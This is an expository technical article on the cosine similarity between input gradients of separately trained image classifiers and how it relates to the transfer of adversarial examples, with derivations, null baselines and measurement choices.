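# Cosine similarity between the input gradients of independently trained neural networks

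## What is an input gradient, and what does its cosine between two networks tell us?

A network's input gradient is the vector of derivatives of its loss with respect to each value of its input, with the weights held fixed. It points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. For two networks trained separately on the same task, we can compute both gradients at the same input and take the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the same small change is the most damaging one for both networks. A cosine of 0 means that the change most damaging to one network leaves the other's loss unchanged, to a first approximation. This cosine matters mainly in the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that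 the attacker has never had access to, and the cosine is part of the explanation.

### Classifiers, losses and small changes to an image

Most of the networks in this literature are image classifiers. A classifier takes an image, stored as a list of numbers (one per pixel and colour channel, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities from the image. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is for an image whose correct label is known. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69.

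Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce it. The input gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. Both are computed by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, so the input gradient takes about as much computation as one training step on that image. If its entry for some pixel is 4, then brightening that pixel by a tiny amount *t* raises the loss by about 4*t*. A negative entry means that darkening the pixel slightly raises the loss.

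Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the input gradient to build a fast attack. They approximated the loss near an image as a linear function of the pixels and asked which perturbation of limited size raises it most. The answer depends on how size is measured. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, at ε. The best perturbation is then a step of length ε along the gradient. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel at ε, and the best perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ limit by noting that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that.

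Such changes can still have a large effect on the output because their contributions add up across the inputs. For a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the output by up to ε*mn*, and *n* is large for an image. In their experiments, a perturbation of 0.007 per pixel, too faint to see, changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph. With a much larger limit of 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, a smaller network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples.

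### Source, target and transfer rate

Goodfellow and colleagues also wanted to explain why networks with different architectures, or trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example, as Szegedy and others had observed. The attacker computes the example on the source model, which many papers call the surrogate, and then tries it on the target model, a separately trained network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target completely, including its weights, and uses the target's own gradient. In the black-box setting of *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker knows neither the target's weights nor its training data and cannot query it. The attacker can only collect similar data, train a source model on them, and hope that the attack also works on the target.

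The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the source model that the target model also misclassifies. Papers compute it over different sets of images. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) divides by all the target's test images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) divides by the images that the target classified correctly before the attack, which excludes the target's ordinary mistakes. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) reports that this choice can change a result by whole percentage points. In its experiments, adding a random resizing step to an attack lowered one source model's success rate by 10.3 points over all images and by 12.07 points over the images that each target had classified correctly.

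### What counts as independently trained

Two networks are independently trained if they come from separate training runs and share no weights. The runs can still use the same architecture and training images and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the images.

The definition excludes a very common kind of pair, two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning takes a network trained on a large general dataset and continues training it on a smaller, more specific one. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured how much two such networks have in common. They trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image architecture, on chest X-rays, some starting from pretrained weights and some from random ones, and compared their internal features using a similarity score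 from 0 to 1. At the first of the network's four main stages, two fine-tuned copies scored 0.82 and two copies trained from scratch scored 0.009. At the last stage, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04. On a dataset of ordinary photographs, the weights of two fine-tuned networks were 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on the X-rays (200 against 255).

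Neyshabur and colleagues also mixed the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions. Performance held up at every proportion between two fine-tuned networks, but it collapsed partway between two networks trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. On this test, two fine-tuned networks are tied together by what pretraining put into their weights, not merely by sharing a starting point.

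An attacker who has only the pretrained network can exploit what it shares with models fine-tuned from it. Arakelyan and colleagues fine-tuned 352 models from 21 families of public pretrained networks, then built adversarial examples using only the pretrained part, by pushing its internal features for an image as far as possible from their starting values. These examples did better than a strong black-box attack that queries the target many times, and were nearly as strong as white-box attacks. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposes using the difference between derived and independently trained models in ownership disputes. The hypothesis is that some adversarial examples transfer to models derived from a given source but not to "reference models" that someone else trained for the same task, so an owner could use them to recognise a stolen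 copy.

Among the 60 deepfake detectors studied by Mamede and colleagues, transfer under one of the two attacks was 21.25 points higher between detectors with the same type of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition). Some of these pairs had the same architecture and others did not, so the difference may reflect both shared pretrained weights and exposure to similar pretraining images. Detectors that were only exposed to similar images share no weights and still count as independently trained, although their pretraining was related.

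### The gradient cosine, with three pixels

Write $g_s$ for the source model's input gradient and $g_t$ for the target model's, both at the same image and with the same label. The gradient cosine is

$$\cos(g_s, g_t) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2 \, \|g_t\|_2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients, and the denominator is the product of their Euclidean lengths. Researchers average the cosine over a set of images to get one number for a pair of networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does this with cross-entropy gradients on clean images, which no attack has modified.

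Suppose an image has only three pixels, and that

- the source gradient is (2, −1, 2), with length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3;
- the target gradient is (4, 4, 2), with length √(16 + 16 + 4) = 6.

The products are 8, −4 and 4, which sum to 8, so the cosine is 8 / (3 × 6) = 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees. The gradients have the same sign at the first and third pixels, where brightening raises both losses. They have opposite signs at the second, where darkening raises the source's loss and brightening raises the target's. Multiplying the target gradient by ten would leave the cosine unchanged, because it depends only on direction. A cosine of 0.44 is unremarkable in three dimensions but would be very high in 150,528, where two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

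### Why the cosine bears on transfer

Demontis and colleagues showed where the cosine enters an attack. Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the target's loss on the clean image $x$, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation. Under the first-order approximation,

$$\ell_t(x + \delta) \approx \ell_t(x) + \delta \cdot g_t$$

The attacker does not have $g_t$. With an L2 limit of ε, the best perturbation available from the source is a step of length ε along the source's own gradient:

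$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2}$$

Putting this into the approximation gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2} = \varepsilon \, \|g_t\|_2 \, \cos(g_s, g_t)$$

A white-box attacker would step along $g_t$ itself, where the cosine is 1, and would gain $\varepsilon \|g_t\|_2$, the most that any step of that length can gain. The cosine is the fraction of this gain that the transferred attack achieves, because $\varepsilon$ and $\|g_t\|_2$ cancel when the transferred gain is divided by the white-box gain. If the cosine is negative, the transferred attack lowers the target's loss.

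In the three-pixel case, take ε = 0.3. The source's perturbation is (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), and the target's loss rises by 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. The white-box gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and 0.8 / 1.8 is again 0.44.

The identity holds for one-step L2 attacks from the clean image and ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Under an L∞ limit, sign alignment replaces the cosine as the measure of the surviving fraction, which changes to 0.2 for the same two gradients.

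### What the cosine leaves out

The cosine gives a fraction but not the size of the whole, so Demontis and colleagues call it only a relative measure. They illustrate this with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers when they use a linear kernel. They trained the models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for source and target. Some models had strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights, and hence the input gradients, small, while others had little. They attacked one target of each kind from the same strongly regularised source, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 1.

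| Target | Gradient cosine with the source | Error under transferred attack | Error under white-box attack | Ratio of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly regularised | 0.32 | 28% | 96% | 0.29 |
| Strongly regularised | 0.88 | 14% | 19% | 0.74 |

The target with the much lower cosine had twice the error because its gradients were larger, so almost any perturbation in roughly the right direction harmed its accuracy. The cosine does track the last column, as the derivation leads us to expect, though an exact match would be a coincidence because error and loss are different quantities. Predicting the transfer rate itself also requires the size of the target's gradient.

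The cosine also doesn't measure how far an image is from the target's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the target's loss on the adversarial example, which is continuous, but a transfer rate depends only on whether the predicted class changes. With two classes and cross-entropy, the prediction flips when the loss passes 0.69. If we halve ε in the three-pixel example, the transferred gain is 0.4 for any image with the same pair of gradients. An image that starts at a loss of 0.05 ends at 0.45, and the target still classifies it correctly. An image that starts at 0.40 ends at 0.80 and counts as a successful transfer. The white-box gain of 0.9 would have flipped both.

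The most serious omission is curvature, because it undermines the linear approximation itself. Networks built from piecewise-linear units divide input space into regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. If a clean image and its adversarial version were in the same region, the gradient at the clean image would describe the whole step between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they are in different regions, and that the network is significantly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, but not against the effectiveness of their attack. The derivation above is therefore most reliable when ε is small or the loss surface has little curvature.

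*TRS* (2021) proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer that captures the dependence on curvature. The bound has the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$, where $S$ is the similarity of the two loss gradients, so it rises with $S$. When the models become less smooth, meaning that their gradients can change faster from point to point, $C$ falls and $k$ grows, so the same similarity guarantees less transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also proves a lower bound that depends on both gradient similarity and smoothness.

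Attacks that take many small steps recompute the source's gradient at each modified image. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the cosine over the iterations of such an attack for tens of pairs of models. After some initial iterations, the source's and target's gradients tended to become less and less similar, so a cosine measured at the clean image can overstate how similar the two networks' gradients are by the end of the attack.

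## What cosine would two unrelated gradients show?

Even if two networks had learned nothing in common, the cosine between their input gradients would almost never be exactly zero. To judge whether a measured cosine of, say, 0.04 reflects anything the networks share, we need a null baseline, the cosine we would expect from networks that had learned nothing in common. The simplest baseline treats the two gradients as random directions.

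### Two random directions

Let $u$ and $v$ be the two gradients scaled to length 1, so their cosine is $u \cdot v$. Suppose that each is equally likely to point in any direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of input values. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate them until $v$ lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of $u$. Its average is 0, because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ sum to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has a variance of $1/d$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) proves the same result from a weaker assumption, that permuting the coordinates or flipping their signs does not change the distribution.

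*ABID* (2020) derives the full distribution of the cosine, which is a beta distribution rescaled to run from −1 to 1. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) writes its density at a cosine of $z$ as a constant times $(1 - z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and 56% of random pairs would have a cosine at least as far from zero as the 0.44 in the three-pixel example. When $d$ is large, the density is close to a normal curve with variance $1/d$, and the average absolute cosine is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.8 standard deviations.

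| Input | $d$ | Standard deviation | Mean absolute cosine | Three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| Small colour image, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 0.0026 | 0.0021 | 0.008 |

About 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero, and *Relevance Supervision* uses that limit as its significance threshold for text embeddings with 768 dimensions. A cosine of 0.05 could be noise for digits, but it is about 19 standard deviations from zero for ImageNet photographs. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) proves that two random vectors in $p$ dimensions lie, with high probability, within $\sqrt{c \log p / p}$ radians of a right angle, where $c$ is a constant. For ImageNet, where $p$ = 150,528, that is about half a degree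 times $\sqrt{c}$.

If a researcher averages absolute cosines over images, the average for unrelated gradients approaches the mean absolute cosine in the table as images are added. The average of signed cosines approaches zero instead, because positive and negative values cancel.

### Why real gradients are less evenly spread

*Axis Tour* (2024) derives the normal approximation for any two vectors whose entries are independent with mean zero, provided that no single entry dominates the sum, so the entries need not be Gaussian. The entries of an input gradient, however, are not independent. In a convolutional network, the last step of backpropagation builds the gradient from shifted copies of the first layer's filters, so the entries for neighbouring pixels are correlated.

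Pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, add to the unevenness. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) analyses an idealised linear network with a fixed pooling filter and random weights everywhere else. It shows that the average squared size of the network's input gradient at each spatial frequency is proportional to the squared response of the pooling filter at that frequency. An averaging filter passes slow changes across the image and suppresses fast ones, so the gradient consists mostly of slow changes, whatever the random weights are.

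They then tested real architectures on artificial datasets in which a single Fourier pattern separated the classes. Even DenseNet-121, a large image network, generalised on only a few of these datasets. When they removed the pooling layers, performance became more even across the patterns.

### Effective dimension

To measure this unevenness, we compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a large collection of gradients. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the gradients' components are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the gradients along direction $i$. The share of the total variance along direction $i$ is $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$.

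In these coordinates the cosine is the sum of the products $u_i v_i$. If two unrelated gradients have independent random signs along each direction, the cross terms cancel when we square this sum and take its average. What is left is the average of $u_i^2 v_i^2$ for each $i$, and since $u_i^2$ and $v_i^2$ each average about $p_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(u,v)] \approx \sum_i p_i^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

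Here $d_{\text{eff}} = (\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2 / \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. If $n$ eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are equal and the rest are zero, it is $n$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out that shrinking one of those $n$ eigenvalues slightly gives a value between $n - 1$ and $n$. The effective dimension reaches $d$ only when all the eigenvalues are equal, so any unevenness widens the spread of chance cosines from $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) derives the same approximation under the condition that the squared lengths of the random vectors stay close to $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, which they do when the effective dimension is large.

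Even a modest concentration of the gradients in some directions greatly increases the standard deviation of the cosine. Suppose that 100 directions hold half of the squared length of ImageNet gradients and the other 150,428 share the remaining half equally. The squared shares then sum to 0.0025, almost all of it from the first 100 directions, so the effective dimension is 400 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A cosine of 0.04 at one image would be well within chance. For the idealised pooling network, an input of 128 values with averaging over windows of four has an effective dimension of about 47, which raises the standard deviation from 0.09 to about 0.15.

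If two architectures have gradient covariance matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$, the expected squared cosine becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_a \Sigma_b) / (\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_a \, \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_b)$. Chance cosines can therefore have a narrow spread when the two networks' gradients are concentrated in different directions, even if each network has a low effective dimension. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the preferred directions differ enough between architectures to identify them. Chance cosines should therefore be larger in magnitude between two copies of ResNet-18 than between a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121.

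Effective dimension describes how widely chance cosines scatter around zero, so it doesn't help if they are centered on another value. When the unit gradients of different networks share a mean vector $\mu$, the expected cosine is $\|\mu\|^2$, and averaging over more images doesn't remove it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) addresses the same issue in text embeddings by subtracting the mean before computing the participation ratio, because a shared mean direction would otherwise dominate the spectrum.

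When two networks are compared at the same image, $\Sigma$ should be the covariance of gradients across networks at that image. Most measurements instead use the gradients of one trained network across many images, which takes less compute because it requires only one training run.

### Measured spectra

The earliest of these measurements is in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which collected normal vectors to the decision boundary of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, near many validation images. A boundary normal is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so it is closely related to the input gradient. The singular values of these normals decayed quickly, while those of the same number of uniformly random unit vectors decayed slowly. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found a similarly rapid decay for adversarial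 perturbations on handwritten digits. Random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled the network on 36% of images on average. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the decay was slower and such vectors fooled it on 1.7% of images on average.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the spectrum of gradient directions as typically long-tailed, citing the CaffeNet result. They call a spectrum "spiked" when far fewer than $d$ directions hold a constant fraction of the total, as in the example with 100 directions above.

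The most precise counts come from hidden layers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, took a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, and computed the gradient of its loss with respect to the activations of four intermediate layers. They counted how many directions hold 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues:

| Layer | Activations | Directions holding 95% |
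|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 105 |
| 5 | 16,384 | 84 |
| 6 | 16,384 | 54 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 36 |

If $r$ directions hold at least 95% of the total, the effective dimension is at most $r / 0.95^2$. This is at most 116 in layer 4 and 40 in layer 7, so the cosines of unrelated gradients there would have standard deviations of at least 0.09 and 0.16. These are much larger than $1/\sqrt{d}$, but they can't be assumed to hold at the pixels, because a hidden layer late in a network may discard directions that the input still has. Cui and colleagues also found a slower decay in ResNet-110. They suggested that its skip connections, which add each block's input to its output, make the derivative less likely to be low-rank.

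There is less evidence for ImageNet inputs, partly because the computation is demanding. *QEBA* (2020) notes that principal component analysis of gradients with more than 150,000 entries takes a lot of time and memory, since it needs many gradients and all of them are dense. The sample size also limits the result, because a covariance matrix estimated from $N$ gradients has at most $N$ non-zero eigenvalues, so the estimated effective dimension cannot exceed $N$. An estimate from 100 images would be at most 100 even if the gradient directions were perfectly uniform.

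*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) took gradients from a DenseNet-121 on 9,000 images, kept the 9,024 leading principal components, and used them as the search space for a black-box attack. The attack did about as well as the naive baseline attack and much worse than one based on an autoencoder, a network that learns a nonlinear compression. This is some evidence that ImageNet gradients do not lie in a small flat subspace, but it is indirect, because an attack can also fail if the directions learned from DenseNet-121 are wrong for the network being attacked.

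Of the spectra discussed here, only those of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues come from varying the network while holding the image fixed. They drew many random initial weights for each architecture and computed the covariance of the gradients for 32 × 32 single-channel inputs. The eigenvalues were uneven, and they decayed faster in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

### The cosines of Liu and colleagues

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, made an early and widely known measurement of gradient cosines on ImageNet networks. They downloaded five trained networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and randomly chose 100 validation images that all five classified correctly. For each pair of networks, they averaged the gradient cosine over these images. Their attacks used the loss $\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is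 the probability of the correct class. Cross-entropy would give the same cosine, because both losses depend on the image only through $p$ and fall as $p$ rises, so their gradients point the same way.

| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

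Liu and colleagues concluded that the gradients of different networks are almost orthogonal, although most of the adversarial examples they made on one network fooled the others. A cosine of 0.04 is an angle of 87.7 degrees, so the gradients are nearly orthogonal, but that cosine is still much larger than chance would produce. If gradients were uniformly random in 150,528 dimensions, a cosine of 0.04 at a single image would be about 15 standard deviations from zero. The table contains averages over 100 images, for which the standard deviation would be ten times smaller.

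Uniform randomness is too easy a test, however, so let's repeat it with an effective dimension of 1,000. This number is an assumption, because the spectra above do not determine the effective dimension at the input of these networks. The cosine at one image then has a standard deviation of 0.032, so a value of 0.04 is no longer unusual. The average over 100 images has a standard error of about 0.003.

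| Average cosine | Standard errors from zero, $d$ = 150,528 | Standard errors from zero, $d_{\text{eff}}$ = 1,000 | $d_{\text{eff}}$ that would bring it down to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 155 | 12.6 | 25 |
| 0.03 | 116 | 9.5 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 78 | 6.3 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 3.2 | 400 |

Pairs of ResNets pass this test easily, but pairs of GoogLeNet with a ResNet may not. Liu and colleagues rounded to two decimals, so an entry of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which is between 1.6 and 4.7 standard errors. If the gradients of these networks were as concentrated as those in the hidden layers of VGG-19, even entries of 0.02 would be doubtful.

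The test is possible only because the averages keep the sign of each cosine. With an effective dimension of 1,000, unrelated gradients would have a mean absolute cosine of 0.025, in the middle of the range Liu and colleagues reported.

The standard error of 0.003 is also too small, because it treats the 100 images as independent draws when the same two networks produce all 100 cosines. If each network's gradients have a component that recurs from image to image, any chance alignment between the two components recurs too, and adding images doesn't average it away. If the cosines at any two images had a correlation of 0.1, for example, the standard error would be about 0.010, which would put 0.04 at 3.8 standard errors from zero, 0.02 at 1.9 and 0.01 at 1.0. I trust the ordering of the table, with ResNets closest to each other, more than any one of its smaller entries.

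Two unit gradients would have an expected cosine of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if each had a component of length 0.2 along the same direction and they were otherwise unrelated. That shared component would make up 4% of each gradient's squared length.

### Baselines that keep something in common

After ruling out random directions, we still don't know what the common component is. The two networks received the same image, trained on the same task, and may have the same kind of architecture. Each baseline below keeps some of these shared causes and removes others.

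| Baseline | Same image | Same architecture | Same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | removed | removed | removed |
| Trained networks, gradients at different images | removed | kept | kept |
| Untrained networks, gradients at the same image | kept | kept | removed |
| Networks trained on shuffled labels, gradients at the same image | kept | kept | removed |

The different-images baseline pairs the source's gradient at one image with the target's gradient at another. It takes almost no extra compute, because the gradients already exist. With 100 images, each pair of networks gives 100 matched cosines and 9,900 mismatched ones. Any cosine that persists in the mismatched pairs comes from directions that raise both networks' loss whatever the image, and the excess in the matched pairs is specific to the image. Mismatched pairs from the same class are best reported separately, since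 two images of dogs may share a direction that lowers the score for "dog". The quick decay of CaffeNet's singular values indicates that gradients at different images are far from unrelated within one network. However, it does not determine the mismatched cosine between two networks, because singular values stay the same when the sign of any vector is flipped, and flipping signs can turn a positive average cosine into zero.

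Comparing untrained networks on the same image shows the effects of the image and architecture without those of training. If the networks have a single output and their random final-layer weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, the average cosine over initialisations is exactly zero, because flipping the sign of the final weights reverses the gradient and both versions are equally likely. The image and architecture can still widen the spread around that average. For example, if both gradients are concentrated on the same tenth of the pixels, perhaps because the object is there, and have random signs and equal sizes within it, the effective dimension falls from 150,528 to about 15,000 and the standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.0026 to 0.008.

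Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues computed gradients at initialisation, which this baseline needs, but used them to find preferred directions rather than to compare pairs of networks. Their other experiments show why the baseline isn't strict enough. They added a faint pattern that revealed the label to every CIFAR-10 training image, placing it along different preferred directions of ResNet-18. When the pattern lay along the first directions, the trained network relied on it and did very badly on ordinary test images. When it lay along the last ones, the network learned the normal features and generalised almost perfectly. The architecture therefore influences what a network learns. Two networks of the same design may agree after training because they have both learned the features that the design favours, and comparing networks at initialisation cannot reveal this effect.

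*FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, all with the same architecture and training objective, and found a mean gradient cosine of 0.14 between them. Pairs of small convolutional networks of the same size but with different seeds averaged −0.08, and the other pairings were near zero. *FlyHack* attributes the 0.14 to the shared architecture and objective together, and testing untrained copies of the fly models would help to separate the two. The −0.08 is weak evidence of a real effect because it comes from only three distinct pairs of networks under four stimulus conditions. If those twelve cosines were independent, an effective dimension below about 60 would put their average within two standard errors of zero.

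Researchers who compare networks' internal activations already run several of these controls. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how consistently the dimensions found in one vision model recur in 162 trained models. Trained models averaged 0.196, while the leading principal components of the raw pixels averaged 0.031, close to the noise floor. Untrained networks predicted human similarity judgements with an accuracy of 0.352, compared with 0.438 for trained models and 0.333 for chance. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measured how much the subspaces used by a language model's attention heads overlap. Random subspaces with the dimensions of GPT-2 small scored 0.0834, a randomly initialised GPT-2 small scored 0.083, and none of its 12 layers exceeded the random-subspace baseline. Initialisation therefore added no overlap beyond that of random subspaces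 with the same dimensions, but gradients, which depend on the image as well as the weights, may behave differently.

*Flag Varieties* also warns that its random baseline controls for the dimension of the subspaces but not for the structure of the training objective, and that a model trained on a simpler task might show excess overlap too. For classifiers, training on shuffled labels addresses a version of this problem. Each training image gets a random label, and a large enough network can memorise them all. Such a network goes through the same optimisation on the same images as a normal one, but has no real relation between image and class to learn. If two of these networks had a gradient cosine of 0.03, a cosine of 0.04 between two normally trained ones would be weak evidence that they had learned the same features.

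Each network should have its own shuffle of the labels, because with a common shuffle both would memorise the same wrong answers and could agree on the training images for that reason alone. The gradients should also come from held-out images, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of memorising particular images with the effect of training in general.

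## How is the similarity measured, and which choices change the number?

A null baseline helps only if a researcher computes it in the same way as the measured cosine, and papers compute cosines in several ways. The basic procedure is short:

1. Choose two independently trained networks, a source S and a target T.
2. Put each network's own preprocessing inside the network, so that both accept the same image with pixel values between 0 and 1.
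3. Take images that neither network saw in training, and keep those that both classify correctly.
4. For each image, compute the gradient of the same loss, with the same label, for S and for T.
5. Take the cosine of the two gradients.
6. Average the cosines over the images, keeping their signs.
7. Repeat for other pairs of networks, and give one interval that reflects the choice of images and another that reflects the choice of networks.

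*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) computes such averages for every pair in a pool of object detectors on a sample of the data, then greedily picks the most dissimilar detectors as joint source models for an attack.

### Preprocessing and the choice of images

Most networks subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If a network receives $x' = (x - m)/s$, its gradient with respect to $x$ is its gradient with respect to $x'$ divided by $s$. Using one value of $s$ for all pixels changes only the gradient's length, so the cosine stays the same. Using a different $s$ for each channel also changes the direction, and step 2 ensures that both gradients refer to the same pixels in the same units.

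Differences in resolution are harder to handle. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and ResNet-50 usually takes 224 by 224, so their raw gradients have different numbers of entries and the cosine between them is undefined. If each network resizes a shared input image itself, the gradients have the same size, but backpropagating through the interpolation adds up the entries of all the enlarged pixels that each original pixel influenced. This removes some of the gradient's rapid variation between nearby pixels. Cosines computed at 224 and 299 pixels are therefore different measurements, even for the same two networks.

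Very small differences between pipelines can also change the cosine. Jiang and Chen compared a network's gradient at an image with its gradient at copies of that image with random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel. Over 200 ImageNet images, the average cosine was 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-B, an image transformer. Two image decoders or resizing filters can easily differ by one brightness level per pixel, so the cosine between the same network's gradients computed through two pipelines might be well below 1. Attack success rates also depend on the software. For nominally the same attack, source and target, Jiang and Chen measured a success rate of 68.6% with one library and 42.2% with another, because the defaults for step size, number of steps and preprocessing differed.

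Step 3 drops misclassified images because following the gradient there would only make a wrong answer worse, which gains an attacker nothing. This can remove many images. Out of 500 from ImageNet, Jiang and Chen's ResNet-50 classified 404 correctly, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations of 8/255 classified 290 correctly. Each pair of networks then has its own set of images, unless the researcher keeps only those that every network classifies correctly, as Liu and colleagues did. This makes results for different pairs comparable, but it favours easy images, on which networks tend to be most confident.

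### Which loss?

Let $z_k$ be the network's logit for class $k$, the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability $p_k$. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x z_k$$

Call the correct class $c$. The probabilities sum to 1, so we can take out the total probability of the wrong classes as a common factor:

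$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p_c)\left[\sum_{k \neq c} q_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_c\right], \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c}$$

The factor $1 - p_c$ changes only the gradient's length, so it does not affect the cosine. The direction depends on the $q_k$, the shares of the remaining probability assigned to the wrong classes. Suppose two networks have the same logit gradients for "dog", "wolf" and "truck", and these three gradients are perpendicular unit vectors. Both networks label a photograph "dog" with 99.9% confidence. If both assign the remaining 0.1% to "wolf", their gradient cosine is 1. If one assigns it to "wolf" and the other to "truck", the cosine is 0.5, although their predicted probabilities differ by at most 0.1 percentage points for any class.

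Using the correct class's logit as the objective would give 1 in both cases. *Great Minds Think Alike* (Wang, Siskind and Wang, 2024) uses this logit for consistency with work on explaining individual predictions, and reports that switching to the probability did not affect the observed trends. However, adding the same function of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so part of a logit cosine may reflect something that has no effect on the network's predictions. Cross-entropy gradients don't have this problem because they depend only on differences between logits.

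Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (*Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, 2023) also chose logits, because the gradient of a class probability shrinks to zero as that probability approaches 0 or 1. This is a good reason if the size of the gradient matters, but the probability of the correct class always gives the same cosine as cross-entropy, as does the loss of Liu and colleagues.

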